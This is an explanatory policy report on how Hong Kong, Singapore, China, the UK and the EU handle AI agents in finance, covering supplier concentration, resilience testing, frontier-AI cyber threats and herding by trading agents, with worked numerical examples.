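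The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. MAS proposed to give firms 12 months to adapt after it issued the final guidelines, but it is unclear whether it has issued them. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when it assesses the firm's risks. If MAS adopts the proposal, the bank will have a stronger reason than its business customer to document the travel agent.

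### Hong Kong's discussion paper

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, addressed agents in stages. In earlier non-binding guidelines on generative AI, it asked banks to let customers opt out, avoid unfair bias and keep boards and senior managers accountable, as Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In October 2026 it published a broader framework for banks' use of AI, based on accountability, resilience and trust, according to Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026).

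Agents featured in more than 60% of the uses that firms were testing in the second round of the HKMA's generative AI sandbox, a supervised trial scheme, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). 信報's *AI丨金融學院籲金融及教育界反思人才培訓* reports a survey by a Hong Kong research institute in which 13% of financial institutions had adopted agents and another 56% planned to. When asked about the challenges of using agents, 49% mentioned accountability.

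The HKMA had published its *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector* by 2 November. It presents preliminary views and creates no new obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response by Kerry Thornhill, a master's student. The discussion paper proposes that banks tell customers when they use agents, offer human help and review, keep meaningful human oversight and make agents' actions traceable. The HKMA said in October that the paper would also discuss a registry of material agents, meaning those important enough to a bank to need closer attention, but did not announce a requirement to register them.

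Thornhill uses an invented loan applicant to show why human review can fail. The applicant earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a retainer, exactly the HK$30,000 the loan requires. In one version, the bank's agent mistakes the retainer for transfers between the applicant's own accounts and refuses the loan. A reviewer can correct that mistake using ordinary bank records.

In the other version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes retainers the client can end with less than 90 days' notice. The applicant accepts that the agent followed the rule, but asks why such income should count as zero. Rechecking the sum does not answer that question, and the reviewer may have no power to change the rule. Thornhill therefore recommends recording separately whether the bank has answered the objection and whether the refusal stands. The response reports no trial with real customers,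 but it identifies how a promised "human review" can leave an applicant's objection unanswered.

On the same day, the HKMA launched Project SAGE, a study of agents that carry out financial transactions, according to *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026). It will examine how to verify an agent's identity and authority. Its possible uses include corporate purchasing, which is close to what the travel agent does. Hong Kong's securities regulator is also considering whether firms need more guidance on agents, according to *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (香港中通社, 2026).

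### Why smaller banks may struggle

Lai (2026) writes in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed the HKMA's paper, but that smaller banks could find model governance difficult. Model governance includes tracking a bank's models, testing them independently and deciding who may approve changes.

Much of this work takes about the same amount of staff time whatever the size of the bank. If testing and reviewing the travel agent takes 60 working days a year, that is less than two minutes per customer for a bank with 20,000 business customers, but almost two and a half hours per customer for a bank with 200. Independent review is also harder with few staff. If a small bank has three AI specialists and all three helped to set up the agent, none of them can check it independently.

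A small bank could rely on its supplier's tests, but the supplier wants to sell the product and may not know the bank's customers. The bank would often do better to let the agent only prepare bookings and have an employee pay for them. This requires much less testing but also saves less time.

Shared tools could reduce the cost further. The HKMA is working with Britain's FCA, the Saudi central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on a toolkit for judging whether a particular use of AI is reliable. It hopes to launch the toolkit in early 2027 and offer it to banks. A common test would save small banks from designing their own from scratch, though it would not cover every bank's customers and systems.

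### One wrong ticket under three sets of expectations

Suppose the agent can spend up to US$2,000 on a booking without approval. An employee asks for a flight to Tokyo on "8/4", meaning 8 April. The agent reads the date in the American order and pays US$1,800 for a non-refundable ticket on 4 August.

| | China | Singapore | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Policy guidelines that regulators still have to develop | Voluntary framework for all organisations | Discussion paper for banks |
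| Who approves | The user, for decisions reserved to the user or needing authorisation | A person, at critical points the organisation chooses | Proposed: meaningful human oversight, with human review for customers |
| What to log | A verifiable record of behaviour in key uses | Whatever the organisation needs to control and monitor the agent | Proposed: enough to trace the agent's actions |
| Who answers for an error | Each side, as user agreements and existing law provide | The organisations that deploy the agent | The bank, to its supervisor |

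**Approval.** The US$2,000 limit did not stop the purchase because the ticket cost less. China's guidelines give the user the final say, but the employee cannot use it once the airline has kept the money. It is also unclear whether the user is the employee who travels or the company that pays. Under Singapore's framework, the bank could treat every non-refundable purchase as a critical point. In Hong Kong, a human reviewer could quickly confirm the mistake, but could help the customer only if authorised to offer a refund. The simplest protection would be a message with the date written out as "4 August", sent before the agent paid.

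Investigators would need records of the employee's original message, the date the agent took from it, the fare conditions it read and the permission it used to pay. They would also need to know the model version, in case an update had changed how the agent read dates. None of the three documents requires such a log for this agent, although a bank must keep payment records under other rules.

China's guidelines suggest exploring blockchain for traceable records. In a blockchain, each block of entries carries a short code calculated from the block before it. If someone later changed "4 August" to "8 April", the codes would no longer match. This would protect the record against tampering, but it would not show why the agent misread the date or correct an entry that was wrong when it was recorded.

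Hong Kong's officials have been the clearest that banks are responsible for the AI they use. Raymond Chan, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement, has said the regulator will never accept the excuse that a machine caused a failure in a bank's controls (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). Financial Secretary Paul Chan also said that institutions must answer for the agents they deploy (Now財經台, *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*, 2026).

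But being responsible to a supervisor does not by itself make a company liable for the US$1,800. The HKMA could make the bank improve the agent while the bank and its customer were still arguing over who should pay for the ticket. Singapore holds deployers accountable, but both organisations deploy the agent, so it would still be unclear which of them should pay. China's guidelines leave much of the question to the user agreement, which the bank or the software firm will probably have written. In all three places, the result would depend heavily on contracts and ordinary law, and a small business has little power to negotiate either company's standard terms.

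### What agent-specific rules add, and how soon they may date

General rules already require the bank to have adequate controls, protect personal data and treat customers properly. Documents about agents turn those duties into decisions that someone has to make before launch, such as which payments need permission and how another company can recognise the agent. Hong Kong's earlier guidelines let customers refuse generative AI, but that does little for a company that wants the agent and worries about what it might buy, which China's three groups of decisions address directly.

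These documents add much less on enforcement and compensation. The FCA's guidance is backed by binding duties, but an authority can combine the two approaches. The HKMA, for example, could use its existing powers over banks' controls while it develops more detailed expectations for agents.

The objection that rules soon become outdated applies to China's guidelines where they name particular technologies, including blockchain and IPv6. Their definition of an agent requires "memory", so it could arguably exclude a travel-booking agent that forgot everything after each trip, even though that agent could spend as much money as one that remembered. A definition based on what a system has permission to do would last longer.

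All three authorities have left room for changes. China's guidelines provide for "dynamic adjustment", IMDA calls its framework a living document open to feedback, and the HKMA is asking for comments before it sets expectations. However, frequent revisions cost firms money and would again affect small banks most.

Human approval at critical points may become outdated sooner than the authorities expect. It suits an AI travel agent that makes a few purchases a day, but not one that negotiates with hundreds of hotels' agents and has seconds to accept an offer. China's plan for registering agents and Hong Kong's Project SAGE both anticipate such dealings between agents, and the HKMA's proposed registry could help supervisors follow them. The registry should also record the model and supplier behind each agent, so that supervisors can use it for more than tracing one agent's mistakes. Otherwise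 the HKMA could list 40 travel agents from 40 banks without knowing that they would all stop working if one developer's service failed.

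## Keeping financial services running when shared AI suppliers fail or attackers use AI

Operational resilience rules require each bank to prepare for the failure of a supplier, including an AI developer that many other banks also use. The EU and the UK have also given financial authorities powers over some shared suppliers, though the authorities have so far used these powers mainly on cloud, data and other technology companies.

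### From an important service to a tested backup

The UK's operational resilience rules, fully in force since March 2025, set out five steps for firms. Suppose a bank offers the savings agent to 100,000 customers.

Firms should name their important services, which are those whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten financial stability or the firm's soundness. Withdrawing savings is an important service because customers may need the money for rent, but comparing interest rates is not, since customers lose little if they have to wait a week to do it.

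The bank sets the longest disruption it can tolerate, which the rules call an **impact tolerance**. It might decide that customers must always be able to withdraw money within 24 hours. It has to assume that the disruption will happen, so it cannot justify a longer limit by arguing that an outage is unlikely. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the most mature firms consider the value and volume of affected transactions as well as duration, so the bank could add a limit of 2,000 failed withdrawals.

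The bank maps its dependencies by listing the people, systems, data and suppliers needed for a withdrawal. If customers can withdraw only through the agent, the list includes the model, the cloud it runs on, the software firm that built the agent, the login service and the payment system. If the bank stopped at the software firm, it would leave out the model.

**Banks should test severe but plausible scenarios.** Suppose the developer's service fails on the last working day of the month and stays down for three days. Each day 4,000 customers want to withdraw money, and an employee needs six minutes to process each request by hand, so twenty employees working eight hours can handle 1,600. The bank breaches its tolerance after the first day, and by the end of the third, 7,200 customers are still waiting.

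To fix the gaps, the bank could hire more staff, but a plain withdrawal form that bypasses the agent would be much cheaper. The bank would then repeat the test with the form in place. The board must approve a written self-assessment of this work, and supervisors can ask to see it.

### Two suppliers that share one cloud

The bank might prefer to keep the agent running by paying for a second model from another supplier. If each supplier is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the two fail independently, both would be down at once for an average of one millionth of the time (0.001 × 0.001), or about 32 seconds a year.

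Now suppose both suppliers run their models on one cloud that is available 99.95% of the time. Cloud failures would stop both models for about 4.4 hours a year, roughly 500 times as long as in the previous example. The second supplier still helps, because a bank with only one supplier on that cloud would have about 13 hours of downtime a year. But to reduce expected downtime to about 71 seconds a year, the bank would have to move one supplier to a separate, equally reliable cloud.

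An annual average does not show whether a bank would stay within its impact tolerance. If a payment service has a tolerance of two hours, 26 outages of ten minutes would not breach it, but a single outage of 4.4 hours would. Switching suppliers also takes time. If the first supplier fails ten times a year and each switch takes six minutes, customers lose an hour of service a year even if the second supplier never fails.

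*Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper that the Dubai Financial Services Authority published with a Cambridge regulatory initiative, warns that a bank may buy from several companies that all turn out to depend on the same models, infrastructure or login services. Although a bank can ask its suppliers what they depend on, it cannot find out from them how many of its competitors would fail at the same time.

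The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record similar concerns from a group of bankers, technology companies and academics that advises the Bank and the FCA. Members working on concentration found it mainly in models and computing power, where firms have few alternatives. They relied partly on a survey of their own professional contacts, which is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 76% of firms used OpenAI's models, which also suggests concentration, although a firm can use a model without depending on it for an important service.

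Consortium members also distinguished fast failures from slow ones. A supplier outage could disrupt many firms within minutes, and everyone would notice. But if an update caused every savings agent built on one model to misread the same notice clause, the supplier would still report 100% availability. Each bank might see only a few odd complaints, and the pattern might become visible only when someone compared several banks. The members therefore suggested that effective testing could require several firms to test together. Their views are not Bank or FCA policy.

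### What authorities can demand of suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms. They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and consider concentration risk before they sign a contract for an important function. These contracts must let the firm and its supervisors inspect the supplier and allow for an orderly exit. Firms must also notify their supervisor of a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

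DORA and the UK's critical third parties regime give authorities direct powers over suppliers whose failure could harm the financial system.

| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three EU-level financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| What a supplier must do | Cooperate with an EU overseer, and follow its recommendations or explain why not | Map its dependencies, test its resilience, report major incidents and assess itself every year |
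| What authorities can do | Demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes | Demand information, commission expert reviews and give directions |
| Last resort | National supervisors make financial firms suspend or end their use of the service | Regulators restrict or ban the supplier's services to financial firms |
| Designations | 19 suppliers on the first list, in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |

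A supplier that refuses to give the EU overseer information can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, the maximum would be €1 million a day. The penalty does not apply to a supplier that only rejects a recommendation. The only other sanction is to make banks stop using the service. This could cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent, so supervisors would probably do it only if they could give banks a long time to leave.

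The UK designated no companies in the first 18 months of its regime for overseeing critical suppliers to finance. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers on which finance most depends. The first four companies designated were those through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 13 July as the start of their oversight. Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures.

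**Neither the EU nor the UK regime is known to cover a specialist AI developer.** The first EU list included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and SAP, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI. In the UK, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported the November additions. The other three are unlikely to include OpenAI or Anthropic, since the headline would probably have named either ahead of BlackRock.

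Several of the designated cloud companies belong to groups that also build AI models or resell other developers' models. A bank that uses Google's Gemini through Google Cloud may therefore benefit from some of the oversight. A bank that buys a similar service directly from OpenAI would have to rely on its contract. Even if OpenAI rents its computing power from a designated company, the authorities could examine that company's ability to recover from a failure but not OpenAI's.

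### Attackers with frontier models

A supplier can also fail because someone attacks it. On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable models available. They said these models could already do more than a skilled cyber security practitioner, faster and at lower cost. Berchem links the statement to newly released models such as Anthropic's Mythos in *A joint regulator warning*.

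In the statement, the authorities ask firms to find and patch software flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate. This includes flaws in open-source software and outside suppliers' products. They say boards should understand the risks well enough to set strategy, and spending should take account of old systems that vendors no longer support. For recovery, they refer firms to practices they published in October 2025.

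The authorities noted that none of this created new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie still advises firms to expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more demanding threat. It says it is unclear whether all firms or only those using frontier AI should consider AI-based defences, and recommends that firms record the reasons for their choice. According to the law firm Freshfields, an industry group called the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group then issued practical guidance, asking firms to name an executive responsible for preparing for such attacks.

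Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers on 31 August. He warned that frontier models could make attacks faster, cheaper and easier to repeat on a large scale, and said that financial firms needed stronger defences, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026). TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* attributes the concern to models' growing ability to exploit vulnerabilities. The letter is not binding, so any detailed requirements on patching, recovery or governance have to come from national authorities.

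The UK authorities gave more detail on 19 November in a set of "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), they believe attackers with advanced systems can exploit a flaw within hours or days, where they once needed weeks or months.

Suppose a bank installs patches once every 30 days and flaws become known at random times in between. If attackers need 30 days to exploit a flaw, the bank always patches it in time. If they need only two days, they can exploit about 93% of flaws before the next patching day.

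The November practices therefore call for firms to replace periodic patching with "exposure management", which means continuously watching for weaknesses an attacker could use, starting with systems that face the internet. They also encourage "hot patching", which corrects software automatically without interrupting the service. Firms may use AI to look for weaknesses but must check its results, because they can vary between runs of the same system.

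Boards should seek assurance that controls will work during an incident as well as on paper. The AI practices are not binding, but they also call for human oversight to be "capable of changing outcomes", which would rule out an employee who can only watch an automated defence. Most of the advice on recovery is in a separate consultation on how firms should prepare for and recover from cyber attacks, described in Investment Week's *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise* (2026). The consultation closes on 26 February 2027.

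Firms had asked for clearer advice and were reporting more incidents. In October 2026 the FCA received the second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, though better detection or more willingness to report may explain some of the increase. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, but this figure does not measure actual damage.

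### When patching causes the outage

UK Finance, which represents British banks, warns that faster patching can exhaust staff, leave too little time for testing and cause outages. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at banks and airlines.

The number of patches is also growing. UK Finance reports that Anthropic identified 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, across 281 projects. Some of the rest may be harmless, but someone has to check them. If a bank had to assess 1,000 flaws a month and each took an hour, it would need about six full-time employees for the assessments alone.

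A bank can reduce the risk of a bad patch stopping the whole bank by installing each patch on a small group of machines first. For example, it could patch 1% of its machines, then patch the rest if those run normally for two hours. This slightly delays protection for the remaining machines. The method works less well for software that a supplier updates directly, because the supplier chooses the timing.

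Banks also depend on how well their suppliers patch, because a bank that patches its own systems within a day is still exposed if a supplier takes a month. Clancy (2026) reported on 3 December, in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, that European authorities had heard calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies.

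The DFSA's paper warns that defensive actions which protect one institution may amplify the damage when many institutions take them at the same time. For example, if a login service showed signs of an attack, 50 banks might each sensibly disconnect from it. Customers of all 50 would lose access to their accounts, even if the alarm was false. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank of England plans to include frontier AI threats in its 2027 operational resilience stress test and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous cyber incidents.

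### Recovering work an agent left unfinished

Restarting a failed agent is harder than restarting a website because the agent may have stopped halfway through a task. The DFSA's paper covers completing unfinished work in its discussion of "trusted recovery", which means restoring a service with confidence in its identities, systems, data and transaction records.

Suppose the savings agent is moving £10,000 from one bank to another when its model fails. The agent has sent the withdrawal instruction but has not recorded a reply. If it starts the transfer again, it may withdraw the money twice. If it wrongly assumes that the withdrawal worked, the deposit may overdraw the customer's current account.

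The bank should first suspend the agent's permission to pay. It can then compare the agent's log with the payment system's records and classify each task as finished, not started or uncertain. The payment system's records are better evidence, since the agent's log may list only planned actions. If the agent gave every transfer a unique reference before sending it, the payment system can recognise and reject a repeated instruction.

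Employees will still need to resolve some cases. If 1,200 tasks were in progress and the records are enough to resolve all but 50, one employee spending 15 minutes on each would need 12.5 hours. Customers' circumstances may also have changed during the outage. A transfer that made sense on Friday could leave a customer short of money on Monday, so the bank should check the original instructions again before completing old tasks.

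After an attack, the bank also has to check whether the attacker changed the agent's memory, its instructions or the list of accounts it may pay. Restoring the agent from the latest backup could restore those changes too, so the bank needs an older copy that it knows to be clean. Restoring a clean agent may take longer than restoring the service, and a bank under pressure from customers will be tempted to restart early.

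### Whether firms can really switch models

A software firm can connect an agent to a different model in less than a day, because many model developers offer similar technical interfaces. Making the agent behave the same way takes longer. The new model may interpret the standing instructions differently, use tools in a different order or refuse requests that the old one accepted. A bank would have to repeat its tests, which it could not do properly during an outage.

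A bank can prepare by testing a backup model regularly and accepting that it will perform less well. Suppose the backup can handle 97% of the agent's 20,000 daily actions and passes the other 3% to staff. At three minutes each, those 600 actions would take 30 hours of staff time a day, which four people could manage. But if the backup cannot detect the actions it gets wrong, the bank would have to limit it to simple tasks.

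How a bank buys AI also affects its options. Consortium members discussed whether renting software hosted by a supplier increases dependence on that supplier and makes it harder to replace. Their survey indicated greater reliance on such services. A bank that rents a finished savings agent may have no right to choose the model inside it. It could negotiate for a tested backup, or at least a copy of its own instructions and records in a form another supplier could use.

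Many firms may also try to switch at once. If a developer that handles 60% of the industry's requests fails and all its customers move to one that handles 30%, the second developer's load triples. The second developer might slow down or reject new customers, and its existing customers would suffer too. A contract that reserves capacity would help a bank, but smaller banks may be unable to afford one.

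A bank could avoid the queue by running a downloadable model on its own machines, but it would need the hardware and the staff to maintain it, and the model might be less capable. For important services, a backup that needs no model is usually better. The withdrawal form does less than the savings agent, but a bank can test it fully and keep it on separate infrastructure.

Regulators should therefore be cautious about requiring every firm to use several AI suppliers. At a Canadian workshop in October 2025, participants generally thought firms should choose suppliers on commercial grounds, because there are few suppliers and leaving one is difficult. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, the account by Canada's banking supervisor and its partners, also records a poll on the best ways to strengthen resilience, in which each participant could pick two options and 27% chose moving AI models to alternative suppliers.

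### Whether developers should have duties of their own

In the same poll, the most popular option was new legislation on AI service providers, which 52% supported, while 44% supported common testing and certification. Just over 50 experts attended the workshop, mostly from financial firms and public authorities, so the poll is weak evidence of what AI developers or the wider industry would accept. Participants recommended the UK regime as one possible model.

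The practical case for placing duties directly on AI developers is that banks cannot inspect what they most need to know about them. A small bank is unlikely to persuade a large developer to disclose its recovery plans, and if 500 banks asked separately, they would repeat the same audit 500 times. One authority could examine the developer once and share the relevant results. It could also see how many banks depend on the same model.

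The security and reporting duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act do not require a developer to keep a model available to a bank. A developer could comply fully with them and still withdraw an old model at short notice, which would affect a bank much like an outage.

Direct duties could also do harm. Banks might treat designation as a mark of approval and check the supplier less carefully. Large developers could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, which might leave banks with even fewer alternatives. Under DORA, financial firms can keep using a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year of designation, which could discourage a smaller American developer from serving European banks. Financial regulators would need staff who understand how developers run their models, and would have to compete with those developers to hire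 such people.

Designating a developer makes sense once several important services depend on it and the firms providing them could not replace it within their impact tolerances. Most agents in finance still do back-office work or answer customers' questions, so few developers may meet that test today. Authorities need to know when one does. The EU can use DORA's registers to find out, provided firms record the model and cloud service each product relies on as well as the company that sold it.

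Developers' first duties could be limited to telling authorities which clouds they rely on, testing their recovery alongside several banks, and giving firms enough time to test a replacement before withdrawing a model. These duties would cost far less than full supervision. Banks would still need their own backups, because a developer with a well-tested recovery plan can still have an outage when payments are due.

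## Trading agents that react alike

When a shared AI supplier fails, all the agents that depend on it stop at once. Even when a shared model works normally, it can lead to herding, as in the earlier example of fifty banks' savings agents emptying one lender. In share markets, herding can also push prices down far enough to force other investors to sell.

In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Small investors may be moving faster. The US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

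### From one signal to forced sales

Suppose 1,000 investment agents each manage £10 million of the same shares, and every £500 million of selling lowers prices by 1%. A news service wrongly reports that a large bank is in trouble. The agents run on similar models and read the same news, so each sells a tenth of its holdings. These sales come to £1 billion and lower prices by 2%.

Some agents also have risk limits. If 100 of them must halve their holdings after a 2% fall, they sell about £440 million more, and prices drop by a further 0.9%. The total fall is now 2.9%, which triggers another 200 agents with a limit of 2.5%. Their sales of about £870 million lower prices by another 1.7%. The total fall is then about 4.6%, compared with 2% after the agents' first reaction. Funds that borrowed to buy shares may now have to sell to repay their lenders.

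Only the first step depends on similar models or data. The later steps need only similar risk limits, and they have happened before with much simpler programs. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) gives two examples. In October 1987, investors had $60–90 billion managed by formulas that sold shares as prices fell. In August 2007, quantitative funds with similar holdings sold them together. Those episodes involved a limited number of institutions, but millions of people could use agents built on the same few language models.

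### Why a larger number of agents may not help

A market can absorb many separate decisions because purchases and sales partly cancel out. Correlation weakens this effect. Take N agents whose net orders (purchases minus sales) average zero. Each agent's order has variance s², and any two agents' orders have correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a covariance of rs² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of agents:

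**Variance of total order flow = N s² [1 + (N − 1) r]**

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how large the total typically is. For 100 agents with s = £1 million, it is £10 million if r = 0 and about £51 million if r = 0.25, although each agent trades no more in the second case.

The difference grows with the number of agents. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is £100 million at r = 0 but about £5 billion at r = 0.25. Having a hundred times as many agents multiplies the standard deviation by ten at r = 0 and by almost a hundred at r = 0.25.

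Kohli uses the same relationship to calculate an effective number of independent traders, N / [1 + (N − 1) r]. At r = 0.25, 100 agents behave like about four independent ones, and adding more never raises that number above four. Kohli combines AI chatbots' market shares with a measure of how alike different models behave, and estimates that the agents would act like about two independent investors, however many clients they serve.

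The formula treats surges of buying and selling alike and assumes r stays constant. A correlation measured on quiet days could understate the danger in a crisis, when more agents reach their risk limits. Correlated trading can also be useful. If a share worth £90 is trading at £100, agents that all sell it are correcting the price.

### Less imitation, but shared mistakes

Some evidence suggests that language models herd less than people do. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models repeat an experiment that other economists had run with 32 finance professionals. Participants trade an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Herding here means only ignoring one's own signal to follow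 the majority.

Hansen and Lee tested four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In one of the experiment's two main versions, the models acted on their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. They made the same trade whatever their signal in 9% of decisions, always against the majority, compared with 19% for the professionals. In the other version, the models acted on their own signals in 97% of decisions and made the same trade whatever their signal in 0%, compared with 51% and 12% for the professionals.

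The models avoided following the crowd partly because they overlooked useful information. In the 2026 version of the paper, Hansen and Lee describe a round in which the price was 62 after four traders had bought and one had sold. A model valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, as if it had not seen the earlier trades. The correct values were 96 and 83, so the model should have bought either way.

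After the researchers told the models when following others would be profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the second version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would therefore have good reason to train away its agents' reluctance to herd.

In another test, the researchers reversed the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the wrong trade every time, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed much as before. If many firms had been using the older model, their agents would all have made the same mistake without copying one another, so the low rate of imitation in the main experiment does not protect against this kind of shared error.

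Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined this second kind of similarity in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between a share's price and its value. The rest of each trade was more alike among more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. But the sample is small, since seven models give only 21 pairs to compare.

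The same researchers also built a simulated market for one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders that bought and sold at random. In a further test, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. Pricing errors in markets with only language models reached five to seven times the level in markets with only random traders. This was a harsh test because all the agents read the same misleading comments and no better-informed investor could correct the price.

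Wang and Saxena studied what agents do when prices fall without any false news. They asked three models how they would trade in 108 market situations, then simulated hundreds of agents that followed the models' answers. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. In one simulation, a large outside seller lowered the price by 9.2%.

Adding 400 agents based on a DeepSeek model increased the fall to 17.3%. With agents based on a Google model, the fall was 10.8%. Agents based on an OpenAI model made no difference because they did not trade on price changes alone. When the DeepSeek agents made decisions more often, once every minute, the price fell by 35.9%. The simulated market was about as deep as the market for a thinly traded share, so the same number of agents would have much less effect on a large company's shares.

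Evidence from real markets is scarce. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) found no study that recorded coordination between agents across firms in a live market. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) describes a model by Meng and Chen in which risk to the financial system grows faster than AI adoption. Meng and Chen test this using the holdings that large US investors report to their regulator, but investors file these reports only once a quarter, so the data cannot show agents selling together within minutes.

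### What firm-level rules catch

Trading firms used algorithms long before language models, and the existing rules also apply to an AI agent's orders. The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, requires firms to test their algorithms, set limits on orders, monitor trading in real time and keep a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their unexecuted orders. In the United States, the market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed credit or capital limits they have set in advance.

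The failure of Knight Capital's trading system shows why such controls are needed. On 1 August 2012, the US broker had new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held old code, which the day's orders activated by accident. This code kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes, Knight traded about 397 million shares while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

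The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, fined Knight $12 million in 2013 for breaking the market access rule. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted trades built up, but had not connected the limit to software that could block orders. Positions in the account reached more than $6 billion. A working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once, and with a tested kill function, Knight's engineers would not have had to search for the fault while the losses grew.

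Herding does not look like a fault to any one firm. Suppose 400 firms each have a limit of £10 million, and each sells £5 million of the same shares in the same minute. Every order is within its limit and every algorithm works as it did in testing, but the market has to absorb £2 billion of sales. RTS 6 requires firms to test that their algorithms will not contribute to disorderly trading but, as with the AI Act's resilience rule, those tests cannot include rivals' agents.

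Circuit breakers act on market prices instead, so they can respond to herding whatever its cause.

| Control | What triggers it | What it does | Weakness against herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU order limits and kill function | One firm's order breaks a limit, or its staff see a fault | Blocks or cancels that firm's orders | Many permitted orders can add up |
| US market access rule | An order exceeds a limit set by the broker | Blocks the order | Brokers do not see one another's orders |
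| US pause for a single large share | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5% either side of its recent average | Pauses trading in that share for five minutes | In a slower fall, the average falls too |
| US market-wide circuit breaker | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Pauses all share trading for 15 minutes or, at 20%, for the rest of the day | It acts only after a large fall |

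When Wang and Saxena added the single-share pause to their simulation, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents shrank from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% fall without agents. The agents' orders waited in a queue during each pause and went ahead when trading resumed.

Controls inside each firm worked better when they also responded to prices. Every agent had two rules that its language model could not override. One froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. With both in place, the price fell by 9.2%, the same as without the agents. Ordinary stop-loss orders, which sell a holding after a set loss, made falls worse. At the same 3% threshold, they turned 400 of 450 price shocks into falls of more than 50%, because each round of sales triggered the next.

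A firm may be reluctant to adopt such a freeze alone, because if prices kept falling, its customers would still hold shares that competitors' customers had already sold. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the freeze at every firm. But the simulation assumes that other investors keep buying when the price is low. In a real panic they might not, and the freeze would also stop any agents that would otherwise buy.

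### What supervisors are testing

The Bank of England is using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI's risks to the financial system. Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that the tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs during market stress, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

Part of this work is a project with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. The BIS's launch announcement, *Project Logos* (4 June 2026), describes a simulated market in which language models manage investment portfolios. The BIS says the researchers plan to compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike, examine stress and test interventions. The partners do not appear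 to have published results yet.

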